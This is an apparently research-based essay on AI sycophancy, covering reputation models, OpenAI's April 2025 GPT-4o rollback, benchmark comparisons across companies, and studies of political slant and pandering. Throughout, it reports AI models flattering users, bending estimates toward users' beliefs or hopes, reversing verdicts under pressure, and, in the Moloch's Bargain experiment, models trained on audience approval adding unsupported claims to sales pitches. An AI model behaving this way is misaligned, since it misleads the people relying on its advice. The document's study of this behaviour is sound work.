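Before any questions arrive, the company chooses a rule that turns the weaker model's honest estimate *t* into an answer *r*. It wants the user to end up, on average, as convinced as possible that the model is as good as advertised. Cheng and Reshidi measure this by the logarithm of the odds, and show that the best rule minimizes the following loss:

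*K* + *D* × E[*α*] + E[*α*(*r* − *t*)²] / (2*v*)

Here *α* is the chance that the user checks the answer. This chance may depend on how far the answer is from what the user expected. E means the average over all the estimates the model might reach, and *v* is the square of the advertised model's typical error, which is 3 in this example.

*K* measures how much the distribution of the weaker model's answers differs from that of the advertised model's. It is zero if the two distributions match. *K* matters even if nobody checks the answers, because the user knows which answers each kind of model tends to give. Even though the user sees only one answer, a timid one is a sign that it came from the weaker model.

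The term containing *D* is the cost of exposure. Even an honest answer from the weaker model tends to miss by more, and a check reveals the miss. If *V* is the square of the weaker model's typical error, here 70, then

*D* = ½(*V*/*v* − 1 − ln(*V*/*v*))

which comes to 9.6. A fall of 9.6 in the log odds turns even odds into nearly 15,000 to 1 against.

The last term penalizes distortion, because moving an answer away from the honest estimate increases its average error. A shift of 2 kg adds 4/6, or about 0.67, whenever the user checks.

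### Why constant checking leads to exaggeration

If users check every answer with the same probability, the company can't change the cost of exposure. It can only weigh the benefit of a bolder spread against the cost of distortion. A small exaggeration always pays, because the benefit grows in proportion to the exaggeration while the cost grows with its square. The best rule multiplies every estimate by the same factor *k*. If *a* is the chance of a check, *k* solves

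1/*k* − (0.3/0.97)*k* = *a* × (0.3/0.03) × (*k* − 1)

| Chance of a check | Factor | Answer when the honest estimate is 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 7.2 kg |
| 25% | 1.19 | 4.8 kg |
| 100% | 1.06 | 4.2 kg |

Cheng and Reshidi conclude that more checking does not solve the problem, because some exaggeration always remains. In this example, though, checking even a quarter of the answers removes most of it, and few users would notice the last 6%. More exaggeration remains if the company advertises less. With a weight of 0.8 for the advertised model instead of 0.97, the company still exaggerates by 23% when users check everything.

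### Why checking surprises leads to sycophancy

Now suppose users are more suspicious of surprising answers. In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, users never check an answer that matches their expectation. They check about 8% of answers that are 2 kg away from it and 20% of those 4 kg away, and the rate levels off at 25%.

The company can now reduce its risk of exposure by moving answers toward what the user expects. If the honest estimate is 4 kg, saying 2 kg cuts the chance of a check from 20% to 8%. This lowers the expected loss from exposure by 1.12 and adds only about 0.05 in distortion. The company can't do this with every answer, because a model that never says anything bold would look weak. Under the best rule, answers are sycophantic when the honest estimate is within about 7.7 kg of the user's expectation, which covers about 85% of cases. Beyond that, the chance of a check barely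 rises, so the company exaggerates again.

Checking more answers doesn't solve this problem if the checking remains uneven. With these numbers, some answers can be sycophantic even when users check 90% of unsurprising answers, provided the rate rises to 100% quickly enough as answers become more surprising. This happens because a single check does so much damage that avoiding even a few is worth some distortion.

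The model also predicts that sycophancy will vary by subject. It disappears where the AI is nearly as good as advertised, because the AI has little to hide. It also disappears where the AI knows almost nothing, because its honest answers would all be close to what the user expects, and it has to move them further from that to look competent. The risk is greatest on subjects where the AI is useful but well below its advertised standard. Advertising a higher standard can increase the risk. If a company does this without improving the AI's legal advice, for example, each check of that advice becomes more damaging.

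### How realistic the assumptions are

In this model, the company commits to its rule, and users know what the rule is. Commitment is a reasonable assumption, because a company shapes answers during training and can't weigh each query as it arrives. Assuming that users know the rule is less realistic, since they rarely know how a company trained its AI.

The model also takes users' checking habits as given, but it isn't obvious that people should check surprising answers more. In this setting a surprising answer suggests a reliable AI, so someone who only wanted an accurate estimate would check surprising answers *less*. Checking them more makes sense if they raise the stakes, as when an employee gets the blame only for mistakes that depart from normal practice.

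There is little evidence on what users do. Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended on the person, with some always checking and others never. If that is typical, the rate of checking is closer to constant, and Cheng and Reshidi's model predicts exaggeration. Checking also seems uncommon, at least for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports a Reuters Institute survey in which 4% of people across 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to original sources. That figure is low partly because many people don't use chatbots for news at all. Among chatbot users who do click through, 44% do so to verify facts, but the survey doesn't show whether surprising answers prompt them to check.

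In the model, the company cares about its reputation because users can leave for other assistants, but no other company makes choices. The model therefore can't show whether more competitors would make answers more honest. More competition might do so if it led users to check more evenly, or it might push each company to advertise a higher standard.

### Why the two models disagree

In both models, a weak source imitates a better one, but different signs would reveal that it is weak. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, it would contradict the user too often, 46% of the time instead of 30%, so it agrees more. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, its answers would stay too close to what the user expects, so it exaggerates how far they differ.

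Cheng and Reshidi trace this difference to the kind of question. If a question has only two possible answers, a source that reports noisy evidence without adjusting for the noise will often contradict the more likely answer. But when the question asks for a numerical estimate, a source that knows its evidence is weak will stay close to what people already think.

But a yes-or-no question can also produce the second pattern. Suppose the ordinary source in the first example shares the user's 70% belief in A. Evidence for B lowers that belief only to 61%, so the source's honest best guess is always A. To resemble a perfect source, it has to say B 30% of the time, against its own judgment. Gentzkow and Shapiro mention this case but don't pursue it. The pattern therefore depends on whether a weak assistant reacts too strongly to poor evidence or falls back on common opinion. Current assistants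 may do either, depending on the question.

The models also differ on whether full feedback produces honesty, because some allow only yes-or-no answers, which can't be slightly wrong. A wrong yes or no is a large lie that feedback is likely to expose, whereas changing 4 kg to 4.2 kg is a small lie that brings little penalty even with feedback.

### Which questions give users feedback

| Feedback | Examples | Gentzkow and Shapiro predict | Cheng and Reshidi predict |
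|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, whatever the answer | Whether code runs, tomorrow's weather | Honesty | Slight exaggeration |
| Slow, or only if the user checks | A diet, an investment, a point of law | Some pandering, unless the truth comes out before the company's reward | Sycophancy if users mainly check surprises, otherwise exaggeration |
| None | What would have happened under a different policy | The most pandering | The most exaggeration |

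The middle row probably matters most for assistants, because it includes much of the medical, legal and financial advice people ask for. Outside evidence could also help most there, if it arrives whether or not the answer surprised the user, as a public audit would.

The two theories' predictions conflict most where there is no feedback. Language models have been found to be more sycophantic on matters of opinion than on objective questions. This seems to favor Gentzkow and Shapiro, but both theories assume that a question has a correct answer, and many matters of opinion don't have one. If someone asks whether a poem is moving, an assistant has little reputation for accuracy to protect, and the user's taste for confirmation explains the praise more simply. Language models have also been found to give in more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This finding is easier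 to interpret because both subjects have correct answers, but it fits both theories, since users can check elementary mathematics more easily and language models are also better at it.

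## Checking whether models are becoming more flattering

If competition were pushing AI companies to flatter users, sycophancy should rise over time at several companies, not just one. A company should also gain users when its model becomes more flattering and lose them when it makes the model less so. Even if sycophancy didn't rise, the market could still be in a pandering equilibrium, because both companies in the two-company game flatter users and then keep flattering them at the same level.

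The best public evidence on gains and losses is about ChatGPT. Some comes from statements by OpenAI and its named executives, and some from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

For their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company hired a firm in early 2023 to measure how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

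That month, engineers produced many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI has said only that the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the claim that HH also increased use comes from the four employees. The newspaper gives no figures.

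The accounts also differ on how clear the warnings were. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had felt off to the team. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but says no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI released the update anyway because test users had reacted well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

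OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and users began complaining right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This correction removed the flattery that had caused the outcry, but it was only partial. OpenAI restored a version from late March, one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained were too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

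### How user feedback tipped the balance

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes in the update: a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while user feedback scores the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

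| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If two teams each make a change that adds 10 points to the weight on feedback, the candid answer still scores higher under either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher under both, so training starts to favor flattery. This can happen without anyone intending it, and testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

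A direct test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, but OpenAI's release checks did not include one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when users in an A/B test like the model.

### GPT-5 and the demand for its predecessor

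In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab helped compare the two models, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues. But some users who protested about its manner said they felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon let paying users go back to GPT-4o.

In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers also got a choice of personalities. If these settings change only the tone, they give people who missed GPT-4o's manner what they want without making the advice worse. But the experiments on warmth suggest that a company would have to work to keep a change in tone from affecting the advice.

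The same month, Turley declared the "Code Orange", with a goal of 5% more daily users. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack said he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" in the message and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users.

The growth target that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report is the closest public evidence that OpenAI lost business because its model was less flattering, but it is far from proof. It doesn't show that anyone left, and slow growth could have had other causes, such as improving competitors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also don't report any instruction to make the model more flattering.

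The "code red" in December is even harder to read as a return to flattery. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*, it came after Google's Gemini 3 won wide praise, with some users saying the new model outperformed ChatGPT. Altman even postponed work on advertising so that OpenAI could improve ChatGPT's speed and reliability, among other things. Turley said publicly that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to "feel even more intuitive and personal".

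OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model some people loved, from ChatGPT in February 2026. ChatGPT still grew from about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. It might have grown faster with GPT-4o still available, but these totals aren't enough to tell.

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, Altman wrote that the company still had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Mowshowitz reports that most feedback on the larger model, Astra, was negative. The main complaint was that it misjudges what users want it to do, which OpenAI could fix without making the model flatter users.

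### Why test users and the public disagreed

The users who tested HH liked it, but the public reacted so badly that OpenAI withdrew it within days. HH may have gone past the level of agreement people prefer. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people judge responses at five levels of validation. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose with validation at first, then fell. But this doesn't explain why HH did well in the A/B test, where users saw the same behavior.

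The setting may have mattered more. Test users see only the praise for their own ideas, and may well think they deserve it. After a release, people can compare the responses they got. When someone whose business plan was called brilliant learns that ChatGPT also called a soggy cereal cafe promising, the compliment loses its value. In terms of the reputation models, the jokes people posted online worked as a public fact-check.

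It's also possible that the test was right about the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, but they may have been a small minority. OpenAI would still have had reason to act, because ridicule can damage a company's reputation with people who have never used the product. Later lawsuits over harm to users gave it another reason.

On either explanation, the backlash restrains only flattery that people can recognize. If an assistant leaves out the best argument against a user's plan, the user sees nothing to ridicule. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can't flatter its users without limit, but weak evidence that competition or public opinion will make assistants candid.

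### Comparing companies

The most direct evidence on a trend comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which compared 102 models and found no rise in sycophancy since 2024. However, it covered only first replies. This is a serious limitation, because when Pulipaka and colleagues tested longer conversations, 94% of the failures that the judge model identified came after the first reply.

Pulipaka and colleagues' results come from a single date, so they can't show a trend, but they do show that rates of sycophancy differ widely between companies' models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, more than twice that of Grok 4.6, which had the lowest. In between were GLM 5.3 at 55.1%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 42.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Grok 4.6 was also the only model that was often cold, failing 26.4% of the conversations that tested for coldness.

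Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested 17 models on everyday choices with two defensible sides. They asked each model the same question 30 times, such as whether a certain habit was good or bad, and kept the question if the model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they started new conversations in which the user stated the opposite preference but offered no argument, so any reversal was a response to the preference alone.

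Models reversed themselves in 5% to 56% of cases. All eight proprietary models, from OpenAI and Google, stayed at or below 17.5%, while the small open model Mistral 7B reversed itself 55.7% of the time. Among the 12 models rated on the voting website Arena, those with higher ratings tended to reverse less. So a model can win users' votes without often giving in to them, although the better-rated models are also more capable, which may be why they win. Newer models didn't always reverse less, since Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, below that of the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash.

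So Google's models did best on one of these tests and worst on the other. Ye and colleagues point out a similar reversal between two earlier tests, SycEval and ELEPHANT. SycEval checks whether a model abandons a factual answer when the user disputes it, while ELEPHANT checks whether a model validates users and accepts their framing when they ask for personal advice.

| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Position of Google's Gemini |
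|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Giving up a factual answer under dispute | Most sycophantic |
| ELEPHANT | Validating the user in personal advice | Least sycophantic |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reversing a verdict to match a stated preference | Least sycophantic (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Yielding or flattering over a conversation | Most sycophantic (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The tests used different versions of Gemini, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also measured different behaviors, so a ranking from one test is weak evidence of which assistant flatters most overall.

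Research has also covered some kinds of sycophancy much more than others. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 studied open agreement with a user's checkable error, and only one studied subtle deference about the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard. A company that trains against the well-known tests could therefore improve its scores while its model still flatters people in other ways. This may have happened with GPT-5. OpenAI reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

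Even experts disagree about which behaviors count as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues had 106 researchers rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged close to zero. Researchers often differed widely on the same behavior. Yet 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic answers. These are opinions, not measurements, and most of the researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed were wrong about how sycophantic advice would affect people's decisions.

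A project at MIT by Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral may make comparisons easier. LaMontagne writes in *AI Sycophancy* that the team distinguishes *numerical* sycophancy, which moves the answer itself toward the user's belief, from *verbal* sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. The researchers plan to measure both in leading models, then vary both in the answers people receive to see how sycophancy affects their opinions and the quality of their decisions. If a company removed its model's compliments but left its estimates biased toward users' beliefs, the model would improve only on the verbal measure. The project is under way and has not yet produced a ranking.

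Figures from real use are rarer. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations where people asked its model, Claude, for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. According to Ye and colleagues, the rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% in the rest. These rates, which come from the company that makes the model, are well below most of those in Pulipaka and colleagues' test, as expected, since that test used scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy.

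The studies agree more on which subjects draw the most flattery than on which companies' models flatter most. Pulipaka and colleagues found the most failures in conversations about family and friends, and the fewest in science and technology. In Jiang and colleagues' test, models reversed themselves 32% of the time on relationships but 7% on the environment. An average over all subjects could therefore stay flat while personal advice became more flattering.

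Users would have trouble noticing from individual answers that a model had become more flattering. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to identify sycophantic answers from the text alone. Given one sycophantic answer and one that wasn't, the best program would pick the sycophantic one about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Two small general-purpose language models did worse, at 59% and 54%. The task was harder than usual because the researchers had told the models writing the answers not to mention the user's preference, but a person reading a single answer has much the same difficulty, because they can't see what the assistant would have told someone else.

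### Training models to win an audience

Companies test and filter their models before release, so released models can't show what unchecked competition for approval would do. El and Zou (2025) simulated such competition in *Moloch's Bargain*, using two small open models, Llama and Qwen. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred.

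El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience had chosen. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterward, GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives results for the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean that the model did no better than it did before training.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
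|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while the trained model described the case as silicone, a claim the product description did not support. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased.

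The gains are measured against an untrained opponent. If every seller trained its model the same way, the advantage would largely cancel out, as it does when both companies flatter in the two-company game, but buyers would still face the extra deception.

The paper's summary makes the effects sound larger than they are. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, which amounts to three or four more misleading pitches among the 1,024 products in the test. The largest increase is more substantial, with Qwen's deceptive social media posts rising from about 17 to 49.

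The simulated audience could not check claims or suffer the consequences of a bad purchase, so the experiment had no penalty for lying. In the only comparison with real people, they chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the untrained model's 56.2% of the time. This shows that the trained model's appeal carries over to human readers, but not that its false claims caused that appeal.

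Two rows of the table also raise doubts about the mechanism. Llama's social media posts won more often after training and became less deceptive. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but barely won more often, so the audience probably wasn't rewarding the deception. Some of the increase in deception may be a side effect of further training, as in the experiments on warmth, where training on ordinary replies also damaged the models. A version trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate this side effect from the effect of audience approval. The simulation concerns messages written to persuade an audience, not advice to someone who has asked a question. Its results make it more plausible that training on approval can erode honesty without anyone intending it, as OpenAI says happened in April 2025, but they can't show how strong that effect is in the assistants people use.

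## Checking for political polarization

Companies could polarize politics by taking opposite sides, as the rival newspapers did. A single assistant could also do it by leaning toward each user's views, but that would leave different evidence.

If companies were taking political sides, their models would answer differently even without information about the user, some left of center and some right. Democrats and Republicans would also choose different assistants. If assistants were adapting to each user's politics, the same model would change its answers when given information about those politics. Neither pattern would be enough to show polarization, because people's beliefs would also have to end up further apart than they would have without the assistant.

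### Most models lean the same way

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how Americans perceive the models' political slant. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's Gemini models the most neutral. Stanford's business school reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

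In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Gemini was again the exception among the major models, but xAI's Grok now seemed the most left-leaning.

In 2026, the Washington Post instead sorted answers by the arguments they contained. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time.

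Much of this one-sidedness came from the test itself. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* describes a replication on two models that removed the word limit, then the other instructions. Finally, the replication dropped fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and kept only those on which at least 30% of each party's supporters favored the answer assigned to their side. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

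| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. Under stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers favored the left at least slightly, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. But the preference was usually mild, and only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were rated solidly left.

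A model's measured lean also varies with the language of the test. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French (*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). All five scored left of center on economics in every language, but their order changed. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, although some of those pairs had been nearly tied. Between English and French, GPT-5.2 moved left on the economic scale, from −5.7 to −7.4, while the much older GPT-3.5 moved right, from −5.7 to −0.9.

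The results also depended on language and wording. GPT-3.5 was 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but the difference vanished when the researchers paraphrased the statements. Results on a second questionnaire also varied by language, but the shifts didn't match those on the first. The direction of the models' lean is therefore much better established than any ranking of companies.

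Rival companies' models lean the same way politically, which is the opposite of what we would see if the companies were dividing the political market between them. The shared lean may not be a response to demand. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* suggests several causes in training, including deference to expert consensus and companies' efforts to suppress bigotry. Those efforts may also steer models away from ordinary conservative positions, because bigotry and those positions often appear together online. These causes are conjectures, but they would explain why the models share a lean. Companies also sell the same model around the world, and a position that is left of center in the United States may be close to the middle among their users worldwide.

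### Grok and other attempts to stand apart

xAI is the most prominent company to have made a model's politics a selling point. Its head, Elon Musk, has promised a politically neutral Grok. Hall writes that hasty changes pushed through by Musk led the model to embrace the name "MechaHitler" and adopt a range of extreme views. Yet in Hall's late-summer results from the same year, Americans placed Grok furthest to the left.

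In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers still favored the left more often than the right. On transgender rights it took only the right-leaning side, which matches Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone at xAI intervened on particular topics, and suggests that Grok otherwise leans left because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their answers.

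Other companies have advertised a political position. Gab, a right-wing social network, offers a model called Arya that it says reflects conservative principles. In the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model's political tilt was "comparable to Grok", according to The New Republic. So some companies see a benefit in appearing less left-wing than their rivals, but they have either struggled to change their models' answers across many subjects or not tried very hard.

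### Do partisans want a partisan assistant?

Taking political sides would help an AI company compete only if enough users preferred an assistant that shared their politics. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's research, Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than members of the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers scored as unslanted. Polarization Research Lab also reports that instructing models to be neutral made users more satisfied.

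This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people enjoyed a chatbot that validated their political views. In another essay, *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall suggests that people may want neutral answers on reflection but still enjoy agreement in the moment. It's also possible that people are more likely to call an answer unslanted when they agree with it, as participants in the chatbot experiments were. In that case, high ratings for "unslanted" answers would partly reflect agreement.

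None of these studies records which assistants Democrats and Republicans use. But probably few people choose an assistant mainly for its politics. A survey that Hall helped run estimates that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT about politics, and the Reuters Institute found that 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week, while only 1% call AI their main source of news. The Hotelling model with several traits predicts that companies will stay near the middle on politics when customers care more about other traits.

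### One assistant, different answers

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) provides more evidence that a single assistant shifts its answers toward each user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often a model's answers were closer to real Democrats' answers than to real Republicans'.

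| How the prompt described the user | Closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

By the study's main measure, the models' answers shifted about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already assume that someone who asks bare survey questions wants a Democratic answer. When asked to describe this person, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

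If this is right, tests of a model's default political lean partly measure how it accommodates the person it assumes is testing it. But accommodation can't be the whole explanation, because telling the models that the user was a student or a retiree, for example, barely changed their answers, even though neither description suggests a left-leaning academic.

A model might also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. They argue that it isn't the only cause, partly because the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right. This evidence is thin because it comes from only six models. Models simply following an instruction to sound conservative could also show the same pattern, since those that started furthest left would have the furthest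 to move.

*AI Pandering* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the user's ideology unstated. Language models played users with different politics and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved toward the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views, though simulated partisans may give clearer hints about their politics than real ones.

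Since ChatGPT and Grok both behaved this way, a user could not have avoided the behavior by switching between them. The newspaper model predicts this outcome once companies can give each reader a private edition.

### How an adviser's tilt changes beliefs

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser that has more information than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare. That objective gives it an incentive to tilt its answers toward what the user would like to believe.

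What people would like to believe can differ from what they expect. Someone who supports a new law may hope that it created 8,000 jobs but expect that it created none. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose the evidence shows that the law created no jobs. Users take the adviser's answer at face value and average it with what they expected. The adviser gives an answer halfway between the evidence and the answer that would leave the user believing what they hope.

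If a supporter hopes for 8,000 jobs and also expects 8,000, an answer of 8,000 would leave that belief unchanged, so the adviser says half that, 4,000, and the supporter ends up believing 6,000. If the supporter hopes for 8,000 but expects none, only an answer of 16,000 would raise the belief to 8,000, so the adviser again says half, 8,000, and the supporter ends up believing 4,000.

| User hopes for | User expects | Adviser says | User ends up believing | Belief after an honest answer |
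|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| −8,000 | 0 | −8,000 | −4,000 | 0 |

The tilt is larger when hopes and expectations diverge, because the adviser has to move the user's expectations further to match their hopes. In the first row, the advice still brings the user closer to the truth, though less than an honest answer would. In the second, it misleads someone who was right. Egorov and Sonin reach the same general conclusion, that the people most at risk are those who don't already believe what suits their politics. This runs against the usual worry about echo chambers.

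The last two rows also show how naive users become polarized. Both users start with the same correct belief about the law and differ only in what they hope is true. Because they mistake the adviser's tilt for information, their beliefs end up 8,000 jobs apart.

Sophisticated users can discount the part of the tilt that reflects their politics, but Egorov and Sonin find that they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the answers respond less to the evidence. In the example, evidence of another 1,000 jobs raises the answer by only 500, so if vague wording lets a user estimate the answer only to within 500 jobs, the user can estimate the evidence only to within 1,000. In the full model, greater sophistication helps people interpret the advice but can make the advice worse. People who are already well informed get more informative and less tilted answers than people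 who know little.

Egorov and Sonin also show how to measure an AI's response to evidence that researchers can't change, such as what a law did. Researchers can instead vary a simulated user's hopes and expectations separately. In the example, raising the user's hopes by 1,000 jobs raises the AI's answer by 1,000, and raising the user's expectations by 1,000 lowers it by 500. If hopes, expectations and evidence all rose by 1,000, the answer would too, so raising the evidence alone by 1,000 must raise the answer by 500. Describing the user as a conservative Republican can't reveal this effect, because it changes the model's estimates of the user's hopes and expectations at the same time.

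An experiment on real people shows that slanted information can change political attitudes. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, participants received information for or against ranked-choice voting, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. Prior exposure to ranked-choice voting protected people against both.

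### The Financial Times simulation

A Financial Times analysis suggests that chatbots reduce polarization (John Burn-Murdoch, "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite", March 28, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media*, 2026). Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) summarizes the part of the argument about incentives: social media rewards attention, and platforms can blame users for harmful content, while AI companies have to answer for errors and their customers usually want facts, often for business decisions.

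Burn-Murdoch had language models simulate users, some with political views based on survey data, and discuss politics with leading chatbots. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that Grok moved most users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them toward the center-left. Hardliners on both sides moved toward the center, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

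This analysis calculated changes in opinion instead of observing them in real people. According to a critical article in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion by weighting the old opinion at 80% and the chatbot's answer at 20%. The article objects that the 20% figure is based on research into chatbots that were instructed to persuade. It also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but Hvylya's account of the results contradicts this.

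A bigger problem is that the formula makes convergence almost inevitable. Suppose two users are at −10 and 10 on a political scale. If a chatbot gives both the same answer, they end up 16 points apart instead of 20, whatever the answer is. If it panders heavily, answering −8 to one and 8 to the other, they still move slightly closer, to 19.2 points apart. They can move further apart only if the chatbot's two answers are further apart than their own views.

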